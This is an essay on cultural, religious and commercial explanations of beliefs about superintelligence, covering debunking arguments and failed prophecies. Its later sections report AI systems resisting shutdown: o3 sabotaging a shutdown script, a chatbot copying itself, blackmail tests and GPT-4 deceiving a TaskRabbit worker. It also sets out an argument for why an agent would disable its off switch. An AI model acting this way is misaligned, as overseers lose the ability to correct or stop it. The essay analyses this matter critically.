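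A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. Of this group, 26 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all adult internet users, have used chatbots to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Some of them may treat the answers as revelation, but others will have asked about Buddhism as they might consult an encyclopaedia.

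Far more people worry about AI worship than practise it. According to the research firm Barna, 65 per cent of practising American Christians and 79 per cent of pastors are concerned that AI will begin to act as a replacement for God. Maimonides' account of the first idolaters gives a reason for this concern, since they didn't think they were replacing God. The surveys don't show whether people who consult chatbots later pray less or leave their churches, which would be better evidence of replacement.

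### India and China

Moravec and Kurzweil's hopes may owe something to Christianity, as Geraci argues. If so, people in countries with other religions might expect different things from AI. Geraci tested this through fieldwork among scientists and engineers in Bangalore, which he describes in *Temples of Modernity* (2018). Ideas about uploading minds and a coming singularity had begun to reach India, but they were much less influential there than in the United States.

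One possible explanation is Hindu cosmology, in which the ages of the world decline and begin again and souls are reborn many times. Someone who believes this would find it less natural to expect a single final transformation, and strange to want a copy of their mind on a computer. Another possible explanation is that engineers in Bangalore have read fewer American books about the singularity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare Indians who have read the same books but differ in their religious beliefs.

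Geraci also describes religious rituals in Indian laboratories. During the festival of Ayudha Puja, people honour the tools of their work, including computers, with flowers and blessings. They don't expect the computers to answer prayers or take over the world, though a strict monotheist might still call the ritual idolatry. People can therefore treat a machine as sacred without expecting it to become superhuman.

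The philosopher Bing Song has argued that people in China are less alarmed by superhuman machines because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers never placed humans at the top of the world as many Western thinkers did. If humans are one kind of being among many, a more intelligent kind is less offensive. That might explain why someone isn't offended by a superintelligence, but it doesn't explain why they wouldn't fear one, since people who don't rank humans highest can still want to live.

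Old Chinese texts also disagree about machines. The *Liezi*, a Daoist collection, tells of a craftsman called Yan Shi who brings King Mu a figure that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious, and Yan Shi takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king is delighted and wonders whether human skill can equal the creator's. In the *Zhuangzi*, by contrast, an old gardener refuses a device for drawing water because he thinks that using machines gives people machine-like hearts.

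Present-day Chinese opinion is mixed too. In 2023 Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. *Imagining AI*, a 2023 collection on how different cultures see intelligent machines, has chapters on both ancient Chinese thinkers and recent Chinese science fiction, which makes it harder to speak of a single Chinese view.

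### Do animist traditions make people welcome robots?

Writers often cite Japan as a country whose religion makes people like robots. They argue that followers of Shinto see spirits in natural objects and sometimes in made ones, a belief often called *animism*, and that Buddhists draw no sharp line between people and other things. In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. The entrepreneur Joi Ito made the popular version of the claim in a 2018 article for *Wired*, contrasting the Japanese with Westerners who fear that their machines will revolt.

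In 2019 a temple in Kyoto introduced a robot that preaches on a Buddhist scripture, and a temple in Chiba has held funerals for Aibo robot dogs that nobody could repair any more. Japanese temples and shrines also hold memorials for broken needles and old dolls, and people can thank an object for its service without thinking that it has a mind, let alone a superhuman one.

Surveys give the claim little support. In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked 467 people in seven countries 14 questions designed to detect negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans and the rest from universities, so they weren't typical of their countries.

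In a larger survey in late 2021, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Agreed | Main religious background |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | Mostly no formal religion, with Buddhist, Daoist and folk practices |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% | Islam |
| India | 71% | Hinduism |
| Peru | 70% | Catholic Christianity |
| South Korea | 62% | Mostly no religion, with more Christians than Buddhists |
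| Japan | 42% | Shinto and Buddhism |
| United States | 35% | Mostly Protestant Christianity |
| France | 31% | Catholic Christianity and no religion |

If animism were the main cause, Japan should be near the top and Saudi Arabia, where the official religion strictly forbids idols, near the bottom. Peru and France share a Catholic background but are 39 percentage points apart. Recent economic growth seems to fit the figures better than religion does, though the samples in China, India and some other countries overrepresented educated city-dwellers.

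The wording of the question also matters. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2019 and 2020 whether the development of AI had been good for society, 65 per cent of Japanese people said yes, compared with 47 per cent of Americans. This gives the claim some support, but the figure for South Korea was 69 per cent. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 16 per cent of South Koreans were more worried than excited about AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Neither survey asked about superintelligence.

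Some scholars think the belief that the Japanese naturally love robots is a product of efforts to promote robots. Selma Šabanović argued in 2014 that Japanese roboticists and officials had helped to create the country's "robotics culture" by presenting robots as a continuation of tradition. In 2007 the Japanese government published a picture of family life in 2025, in which a household robot helps a traditional three-generation family. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson reads such plans as a way to preserve old roles for women and avoid immigration.

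A fairer test would compare people within Japan. If those who believe that objects have spirits were more comfortable with robots than people of the same age and education who don't, religion would be a plausible cause.

### White machines

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) examines a cultural assumption in the English-speaking West, where engineers, illustrators and film-makers usually present intelligent machines as white, both in race and in colour. White actors play the Terminator and the replicants in *Blade Runner*, chatbots tend to speak standard middle-class English, and the more human a robot looks in a stock image, the more European its features are.

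People see race in robots. In a 2018 experiment that Cave and Dihal cite, Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match the skin of white or Black people. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants assigned the robot the matching race, although they could choose "does not apply". In a video game where players had to shoot only armed targets, they showed a bias against Black robots similar to that against Black people.

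The simplest explanation for why machines are portrayed as white is that white designers unthinkingly make them look like themselves. Cave and Dihal partly accept this, but point out that the film industry has often given aliens the features of other races, as with Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*. They suggest that white people also picture a superior mind as white because their culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with whiteness. They also suggest that white robot servants let people imagine a life of leisure in which people of colour aren't needed even as servants.

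They conclude from this that white people who fear superintelligence imagine it as a better version of themselves, even in stories modelled on slave revolts. This image may also direct attention to the wrong victims, since people worry about lawyers losing their jobs and overlook the poorer people already affected by automated decisions.

The evidence for the pattern is better than the evidence for its causes. Most leading roles in Hollywood have gone to white actors, so white robots might only reflect ordinary casting. Aliens are a useful comparison, but writers usually want aliens to seem foreign, whereas an android often has to pass as one of its makers. To test whether intelligence makes the difference, researchers could check if film-makers cast brilliant machines as white more often than stupid ones, and more often than human characters in similar parts. The third explanation, about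 a world without people of colour, would be harder to test this way.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's whole approach, arguing that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This is beside the point, because Cave and Dihal were writing about how people portray AI, and mathematics doesn't explain why people portray it with blue eyes.

In *More than Skin Deep*, the philosopher Shelley Park (2021) accepts much of their argument but thinks it leaves out too much. She observes that many designers are men who build machines in the image of an ideal daughter, wife or secretary. Companies sell patient female assistants, even though stock images show a solitary male thinker. Park also doubts that whiteness in films always stands for intelligence. Some white machines are innocent children or failing old models, and she reads the Terminator as a "dark"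 savage although the actor is white.

Park's examples weaken the claim that a white machine is white *because* it is clever. One could answer that white characters can be anything from geniuses to thugs, while others get only a few roles. *Ex Machina* fits this answer, since its white android, Ava, is eloquent and outwits the men who test her, while Kyoko, who looks East Asian, is a silent servant. Park also uses Kyoko to argue that hiring more varied actors won't help if the parts remain the same. She thinks the series *Westworld* and *Humans* do better because their machines remember how people have abused them, and the audience can see whose fantasy the machines were built to serve.

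## Does a religious origin or a commercial motive discredit a prediction?

An explanation of why people picture superintelligence as they do can easily become a reason for not expecting it. If people believe in it because they grew up with the Book of Revelation or *The Terminator*, or because an AI company wants their money, the belief seems less credible. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about colour, free will, mathematics, religion and much else. They all use an explanation of why people hold a belief to question whether it is justified.

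### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes that *p*.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
3. The person's belief that *p* is therefore unjustified.

Tossing a coin is an obvious off-track process. Someone who realises that their belief came from a coin toss has no reason to keep it. Self-interest and vanity are more common off-track processes. Kahane mentions a mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

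An unjustified belief can still be true, just as a coin toss can give the right answer. Rejecting a claim as false merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then the company that made it warns you about it. If the company was 90 per cent likely to give the warning if the danger was real, and 80 per cent likely if it wasn't, your estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. If the company would have warned you in any case, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall to zero.

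The first premise is harder to establish than it seems, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe, or prompted him to look for reasons that then sustained the belief. A debunker has to show that the off-track cause leaves "no space" for causes that track the truth.

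Beliefs that rest on intuition are the most easily discredited by their origins, because nothing else supports them. Forecasts of superintelligence vary in how much they rely on intuition. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has steps that anyone can check. But those steps do not yield Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than ten per cent chance of human extinction. That estimate depends partly on Hubinger's judgement, so it is fair to ask what has influenced that judgement.

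### Cegłowski and the visitors in robes

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb about why clever people fall for the idea of superintelligence. The text of the talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is still popular with sceptics. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.

Cegłowski asks us to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. We could take the *inside view* and examine their arguments, or take the *outside view* and conclude that they belong to a cult because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, even if we can't answer their arguments. He had reason to distrust his own judgement, because he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through a dark forest, and would sometimes pull over, convinced that a UFO was about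 to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who found one crackpot history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other.

Cegłowski thinks that belief in superintelligence, seen from the outside, is "Religion 2.0". In his view, it lets atheists have the comforts of faith by imagining that they will build God instead of believing in him. He counts four routes to immortality in it, one of which depends on whoever runs our simulated universe having kept backups. He also describes the usual urgency and adds, "And of course, they need money!" He says the arguments are hard to give up once people accept them because they appeal to religious instincts.

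This plausibly explains why Kurzweil believes in the singularity. It works less well for people who expect only a catastrophe, although many people have held frightening religious beliefs, such as a belief in hell.

He also gave eleven arguments that don't depend on where the idea came from. One is that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, so superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Another is that nobody can become a better neurosurgeon by operating on the part of their own brain that does neurosurgery. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, answers the arguments one at a time. An AI with an internet connection could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put the cat in the carrier. And a program can rewrite and copy its own code, which a surgeon can't do with a brain.

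One of Cegłowski's complaints is out of date. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of 2016. Researchers now run experiments in which AI systems can deceive or blackmail people.

MIRI objects to the outside view by pointing out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we can tell them apart only by their arguments and results. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. The outside view counts as much against a true unusual belief as against a false one. MIRI also lists five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. They include the orthogonality thesis and the claim that self-improvement could double a machine's ability in a time closer to weeks than to years.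 Critics can use the list to find specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that evidence would change anyone's mind at MIRI.

Scott Alexander's problem remains, though, because "look at the arguments" is poor advice for someone who finds every clever argument convincing. That person is right to start out suspicious and should ask for evidence that is easier to judge, such as an experiment that outsiders have repeated.

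### Are films evidence?

Yudkowsky, whom Cegłowski's talk criticises, also complains about where beliefs come from. More than half the time, when he brings up advanced AI, people first respond by comparing it with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In Read the Sequences' *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he explains why such comparisons mislead people even if nobody thinks the stories are true.

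Storytellers need a plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, though this may be far more probable than a war that human heroes win. Correcting for drama isn't enough to turn a story into a forecast, because an author must also choose a single future and can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent details, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3 per cent.

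A film also determines which question people ask. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, it takes 98 bits to narrow them down to four and two more to pick out one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a future worth discussing, and people who start by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have skipped that step.

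People treat *The Terminator* as a historical case when they point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in the film. Yudkowsky once did the same with a novel. Somebody cited one of Vinge's characters as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

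The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it was in a film. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer skluug argues that people who worry about AI should stop saying that it is nothing like *The Terminator*. They usually object that real AI wouldn't hate us, but Skynet doesn't hate people either. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL also turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Both machines protect themselves as a means to an end, much as Bostrom predicts.

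Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but also suggests that such stories are popular because their premises are plausible. Implausible stories, such as those about vampires, are popular too. Skluug borrows a better point from the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for work on asteroids. The films were not evidence that an asteroid might hit the Earth, but it would have been a mistake to ignore the astronomers because of them.

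Fiction did contribute to the expectation of superintelligence. In Lawfare, the political scientist Henry Farrell says that the movement around it drew its ideas from "a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction". The philosophy offers reasons for the expectation, which makes it harder to debunk by pointing to its origins. Good had met the idea in science fiction, and then gave an argument for it. In Kahane's terms, the stories may have led him to the belief without being his justification for it.

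### Do people see themselves in the machine?

Another explanation is that people project their own motives onto machines. Cegłowski compares believers in superintelligence to nine-year-olds who camp in the backyard, cast shadows on the tent with their flashlights, and mistake the shadows for a monster. Ted Chiang thinks the imagined superintelligence is modeled on the corporation, which pursues a single goal regardless of the harm to everyone else.

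In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), the science writer Amanda Gefter checks two popular stories against the transcripts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a TaskRabbit worker and claimed to have impaired vision. But the researchers had told the model to hire somebody, given it an account, a credit card and a false name, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". But the testers had told that chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost".

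When Gefter asked Hinton about this, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, saying that someone you send for coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the resources in the world. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that only something with a body it must constantly maintain, as a living cell does, could care about surviving. A robot with such a body might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

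Gefter's corrections are useful, and people who tell these stories should mention the instructions. But Gefter also concludes that we needn't fear AIs resisting shutdown unless we tell them to, and Mitchell's example doesn't show that. The person you send for coffee won't take over the world, but will step out of the way of a bus without being told to. And even if Di Paolo is right about caring, an AI could protect itself without caring about its survival, just as a chess program defends its queen without caring about it.

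Chiang's explanation may even support the fear. If corporations do harm people while pursuing a simple goal, then someone who worries about AI because of how corporations behave is generalising from a real case rather than a fictional one. The worry might still be wrong, since an AI isn't a corporation.

### Who gains from talk of godlike AI?

In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that the prophecy of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". He says executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to build it. Investors stop asking about ordinary profits, and governments prepare for hypothetical systems while existing software monitors warehouse workers' bathroom breaks.

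Other critics repeated the charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. O'Connell (2026) wrote in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us all* that apocalyptic ideas add to the hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was harsher about the experts, writing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In October he complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had hardly questioned the "provenance" of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims.

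Journalists should certainly ask about commercial motives. Working at an AI company teaches people how the systems behave, but it also gives them a reason to think the systems are important. But the commercial explanation fits some speakers much better than others. Sam Altman gains if investors believe that OpenAI is about to build a superintelligence. Coxon gave up a job, and MacInnes, in *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*, quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt." A marketer would also deny it, but the resignation is harder to explain as marketing. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Promoting AI is also an unlikely motive for Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. According to The Spectator, they want a treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence, and Soares would bomb data centres as a last resort.

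The warnings are also older than the companies. Long before OpenAI had investors, Butler and Turing expected machines to take over. MIRI quotes a passage from Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that two rival powers will build ever larger machines to plan their wars. The character expects that parliaments will have to give the machines whatever they demand, because any delay would help the other side.

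The industry didn't invent the idea, but may still be the reason so many people now believe it. O'Sullivan traces the idea to von Neumann and Good, and says it spread because a well-funded movement promoted it. The debunking argument could therefore work against somebody who believes in superintelligence only because executives keep talking about it, but not against somebody who has read Good and checked the steps of his argument.

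In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence to a bundle of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), van Geuns says eugenics was so ordinary that the association is "too pervasive to function as a simple taint", which is a reason not to give this ancestry much weight. Francis Galton, who named eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on history, that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

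The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects mainly to the word "superhuman". *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) calls talk of superhuman AI an ideology that devalues human agency. At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solves problems faster. Vallor nevertheless agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unpredictable AI in charge of critical infrastructure is dangerous. People may be unable to control a machine even if it is inferior to them in every way that matters to Vallor.

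Much of this criticism would stand even if the forecasts were right. O'Sullivan writes that "The fundamental question isn't whether AGI is coming" but who benefits from the belief that it is. He argues that workers and citizens should have more say over AI whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why ruthless private companies have so much power over the future, whether or not AI will cause our extinction. The question becomes more urgent if extinction is possible.

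### Motives for staying calm

People who expect life to go on much as before have motives too. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains from telling politicians that its products are safe. A writer who campaigns for workers' rights has a reason to hope the public won't worry about extinction instead. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, that the consequences would be so dreadful that we should hope machines can't think. He thought it might appeal especially to intellectuals, because they value the power of thought more than others do.

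Reassuring predictions can have religious origins too. In Genesis 8:22, God promises after the Flood that seedtime and harvest will not cease while the earth remains. US congressman John Shimkus read the passage at a 2009 hearing on climate change as a reason not to expect a catastrophe. If a biblical origin discredited forecasts of doom, it would also discredit this one.

Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Someone who wants to use one against only one side has to show that this side has no independent evidence, which requires examining the evidence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes straight to the evidence. The reviewer wishes the book's unstated premises were fatally flawed but admits to being unable to say that they are, and complains that the book doesn't do enough to defend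 them.

### One claim without its ancestors

One claim is that AI agents will sometimes act to avoid being shut down, even though nobody has told them to protect themselves. It comes from all the suspect sources, and each has added something we should discard.

| Source | Example | What to discard |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Angels who rebel against their maker | The idea that the machine would resent us |
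| Fiction | HAL and Skynet | The dramatic fight, and any guess about how it would end |
| Projection | Animals and people, who evolved to survive | The assumption that anything clever wants to live |
| Commercial interest | Frightening stories about a company's own models | Stories that leave out what the testers told the model |

One remaining argument uses none of these. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. Its chance of finishing is 45 per cent if it leaves the switch alone and 90 per cent if it disables it. An agent that cared only about finishing would disable the switch. But if training had also made it value letting people stop it, and it valued this more than the extra 45 percentage points, it would leave the switch alone. The argument shows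 when an agent would resist, but we need experiments to find out whether real agents meet those conditions.

The test behind Hinton's story is weak evidence, because the testers had told the model that only its goal mattered. The blackmail tests are better evidence, but a strict debunker might disregard them because Anthropic ran them. In 2025 a non-profit, Palisade Research, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before o3 had finished. Palisade instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, but o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Palisade also has an interest in the result, since it exists to warn people about AI and depends on donors, but other researchers can repeat the test.

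The influence of fiction is harder to rule out, because models are trained on it. A model that sabotages a shutdown may be imitating HAL, or it may have learned in training that getting round obstacles earns rewards. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the behaviour, but the prediction is only that agents will sometimes resist shutdown, and that is true either way.

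The remaining evidence supports the claim as worded. It doesn't show that the models want to live, that they could prevent a determined operator from switching them off, or how often agents resist in ordinary work.

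## Do failed prophecies of the past count against this one?

Many people have predicted that the world was about to end or change completely, and it has carried on. Some critics infer that the people who now expect superintelligence are probably wrong too. Unlike a debunking argument, this one doesn't depend on where the expectation came from, so it can apply even to a belief from a respectable source. It requires only a record of failed predictions and a reason to think that the new forecast is of the same kind.

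### Miller and the bombers

In 1831 William Miller, a self-taught American, began telling churches in New England that Christ would return in about 1843. Ryrie (2017) explains in *America's Advents* that Miller, a former religious sceptic, set out after his conversion to resolve the Bible's apparent contradictions by hard work and common sense. The Book of Daniel says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean Christ's return. He counted from the order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC, which brought him to 1843.

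Several other calculations led him to the same year, which must have impressed people, but he found them after many false starts. Someone who can choose both the starting point and the meaning of each symbol can make many calculations give the same year.

Miller's followers printed about four million copies of their publications in four years. When the year he had named ended in March 1844, the preacher Samuel Snow moved the date to 22 October. Some believers gave up their jobs or left their crops in the field. Stories of crowds in white robes on hilltops seem to be mostly malicious inventions. When the day passed, believers were disappointed, and Miller admitted that he had been wrong. Another believer, Hiram Edson, decided that the date was right and that Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven, a claim nobody on earth could check. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of Edson's version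 and stopped setting dates.

Secular experts have also predicted the end of civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament that in the next war enemy aircraft could bomb any town within reach in the first five minutes. He expected that war to wipe out European civilisation. CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020) reprints his most famous line, "The bomber will always get through". By the 1930s, according to Holman's *The Next War in the Air*, pacifists and militarists alike believed that bombing could defeat Britain within days or weeks.

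In 1937 a government committee estimated that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and wound 1.2 million. Holman's blog post *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008) reconstructs such a figure from official assumptions of the time. The assumptions were that Germany would drop 3,500 tons of bombs on London on the first day and 700 tons a day after that, and that each ton would kill or seriously wound 48 people. That makes 168,000 casualties on the first day and more than two million in two months. Actual casualties over the whole war were about a tenth of the two-month figure.

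The forecasters were still right that bombing would get much worse. According to Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), German air raids killed or seriously wounded about 600 people in Britain in the worst month of the First World War, and more than 16,000 in the worst month of the Second. Anyone who had ignored Baldwin's warning because Miller's prophecy failed would have been unprepared for the Blitz.

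*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, describes a long series of predicted catastrophes that begins with the air-war scare, continues with nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and ends with AI. Landau-Taylor argues that in each case people went from claiming that a technology could destroy civilisation to claiming that it soon would, and that the public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest.

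Many people said that civilisation would end if the superpowers fought a nuclear war, and the superpowers haven't fought one, so that forecast hasn't failed. Landau-Taylor also says that new equipment, which most rich countries made compulsory, solved industrial pollution. People may have prevented part of what the forecasters predicted because they took the warnings seriously. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs its own assessment, so the past failures are mainly a reason to doubt claims that a predicted disaster will happen soon.

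### Do believers learn from failure?

Many people think that believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing even harder. If so, the confidence of AI forecasters who have already missed a date would tell us little about their evidence. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group they had secretly joined. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. When nothing happened, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, members who had hardly tried to win converts before then began to do so eagerly.

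Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this against the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. The group had in fact been seeking converts for months, sending out press releases, planning a book and trying hard to recruit some visiting teenagers. It broke up soon after the prophecy failed. The two dozen books of Martin's later teachings don't defend the prophecy.

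The researchers also interfered. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he dismissed Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin promptly wrote the message about the light. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

Kelly is convincing about the recruiting and the interference, but less so about how completely the leaders gave up their beliefs. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead said that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly treats these statements as backing down, but they also resemble what Edson did in 1844. The historian Aaron Gulyas says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure.

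One group can't show what usually happens. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that religious groups generally survive failed prophecies. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly answers that scholars have mostly studied the survivors, because groups that collapse are harder to find. Even in the published cases, the group most often ended. Groups that relied on the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's revelations, which may help explain why the Adventists lasted.

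So believers often do give up. People have kept forecasting superintelligence after several predicted dates passed, perhaps out of stubbornness, or perhaps because computers kept improving. Miller's followers had no comparable progress to encourage them.

### Choosing the comparison

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone uses to judge how likely a new case is. Forecasting this way can work very well. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they usually finished such work one day before the deadline, so they would have made a better forecast from their record than from their plans.

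In a 2005 exchange on a mailing list, Yudkowsky argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because nobody had a record of past superintelligences. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed collecting predictions of supposedly unique events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess the result before choosing the class of predictions, and asked why they shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that detailed reasoning is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it.

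A LessWrong user called taw dismissed the singularity, arguing that beliefs in the coming of a new world had a success rate of zero. Hanson preferred to compare it with earlier jumps in growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the population of hunters before it, and that industry cut the economy's doubling time to about 15 years. Yudkowsky offered a third reference class, and it is easy to add more. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

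| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world (taw) | Miller, Martin | It won't arrive |
| Jumps in the rate of growth (Hanson) | Farming, industry | The economy could start doubling every week or two |
| New sources of complex design (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, human intelligence | The change will be greater than most people expect |
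| Expert warnings about a new weapon | Bombers | It will do real harm, but less than experts fear |
| Promises by AI researchers | The 1960s, Japan's Fifth Generation project | It will take longer than they say |

Each comparison identifies a real similarity, but we can't tell from the table which one matters. Past trends don't settle the date either. A 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* suggests they point to a shift to much faster growth in roughly a century and a half.

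Yudkowsky prefers to work out what a self-improving machine would do and draw only vague conclusions. Hanson replied that he had examined those arguments at length and wasn't trying to end the discussion. Reasoning about causes can also go wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that Yudkowsky made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions about technology at every stage of his career. These predictions form a narrow and fairly good reference class, because the same person made them all. The post's author later wrote that its conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky needed a better defence or should be removed.

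Some critics compare the forecasting records of evangelical preachers, climate scientists and AI researchers. Seventeen climate models from 1970 to 2000 all projected warming, and ten of them got the amount about right. Preachers who announce the end of the world have no such successes. AI researchers have often promised too much. Japan, for example, spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation project and ended it in 1992 with little to show for it. The critics conclude that we should trust the climate scientists and treat the AI researchers more like the preachers.

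This is a better test than asking whether a warning sounds religious. The old promises, though, were mostly about how soon machines would think. Their failure is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a superhuman machine once they had one. Similarly, the success of the climate models doesn't show that global warming would end civilisation.

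### Nobody records the end of the world

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. Suppose that humanity faced a 20 per cent chance of extinction in each of ten centuries. Its chance of surviving all ten would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If it did survive, historians would find only failed predictions of extinction, just as they would in a world that had never been in danger. They therefore could not use those failures to work out how great the danger had been. Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of safety, because people are more likely to survive when the danger is small.

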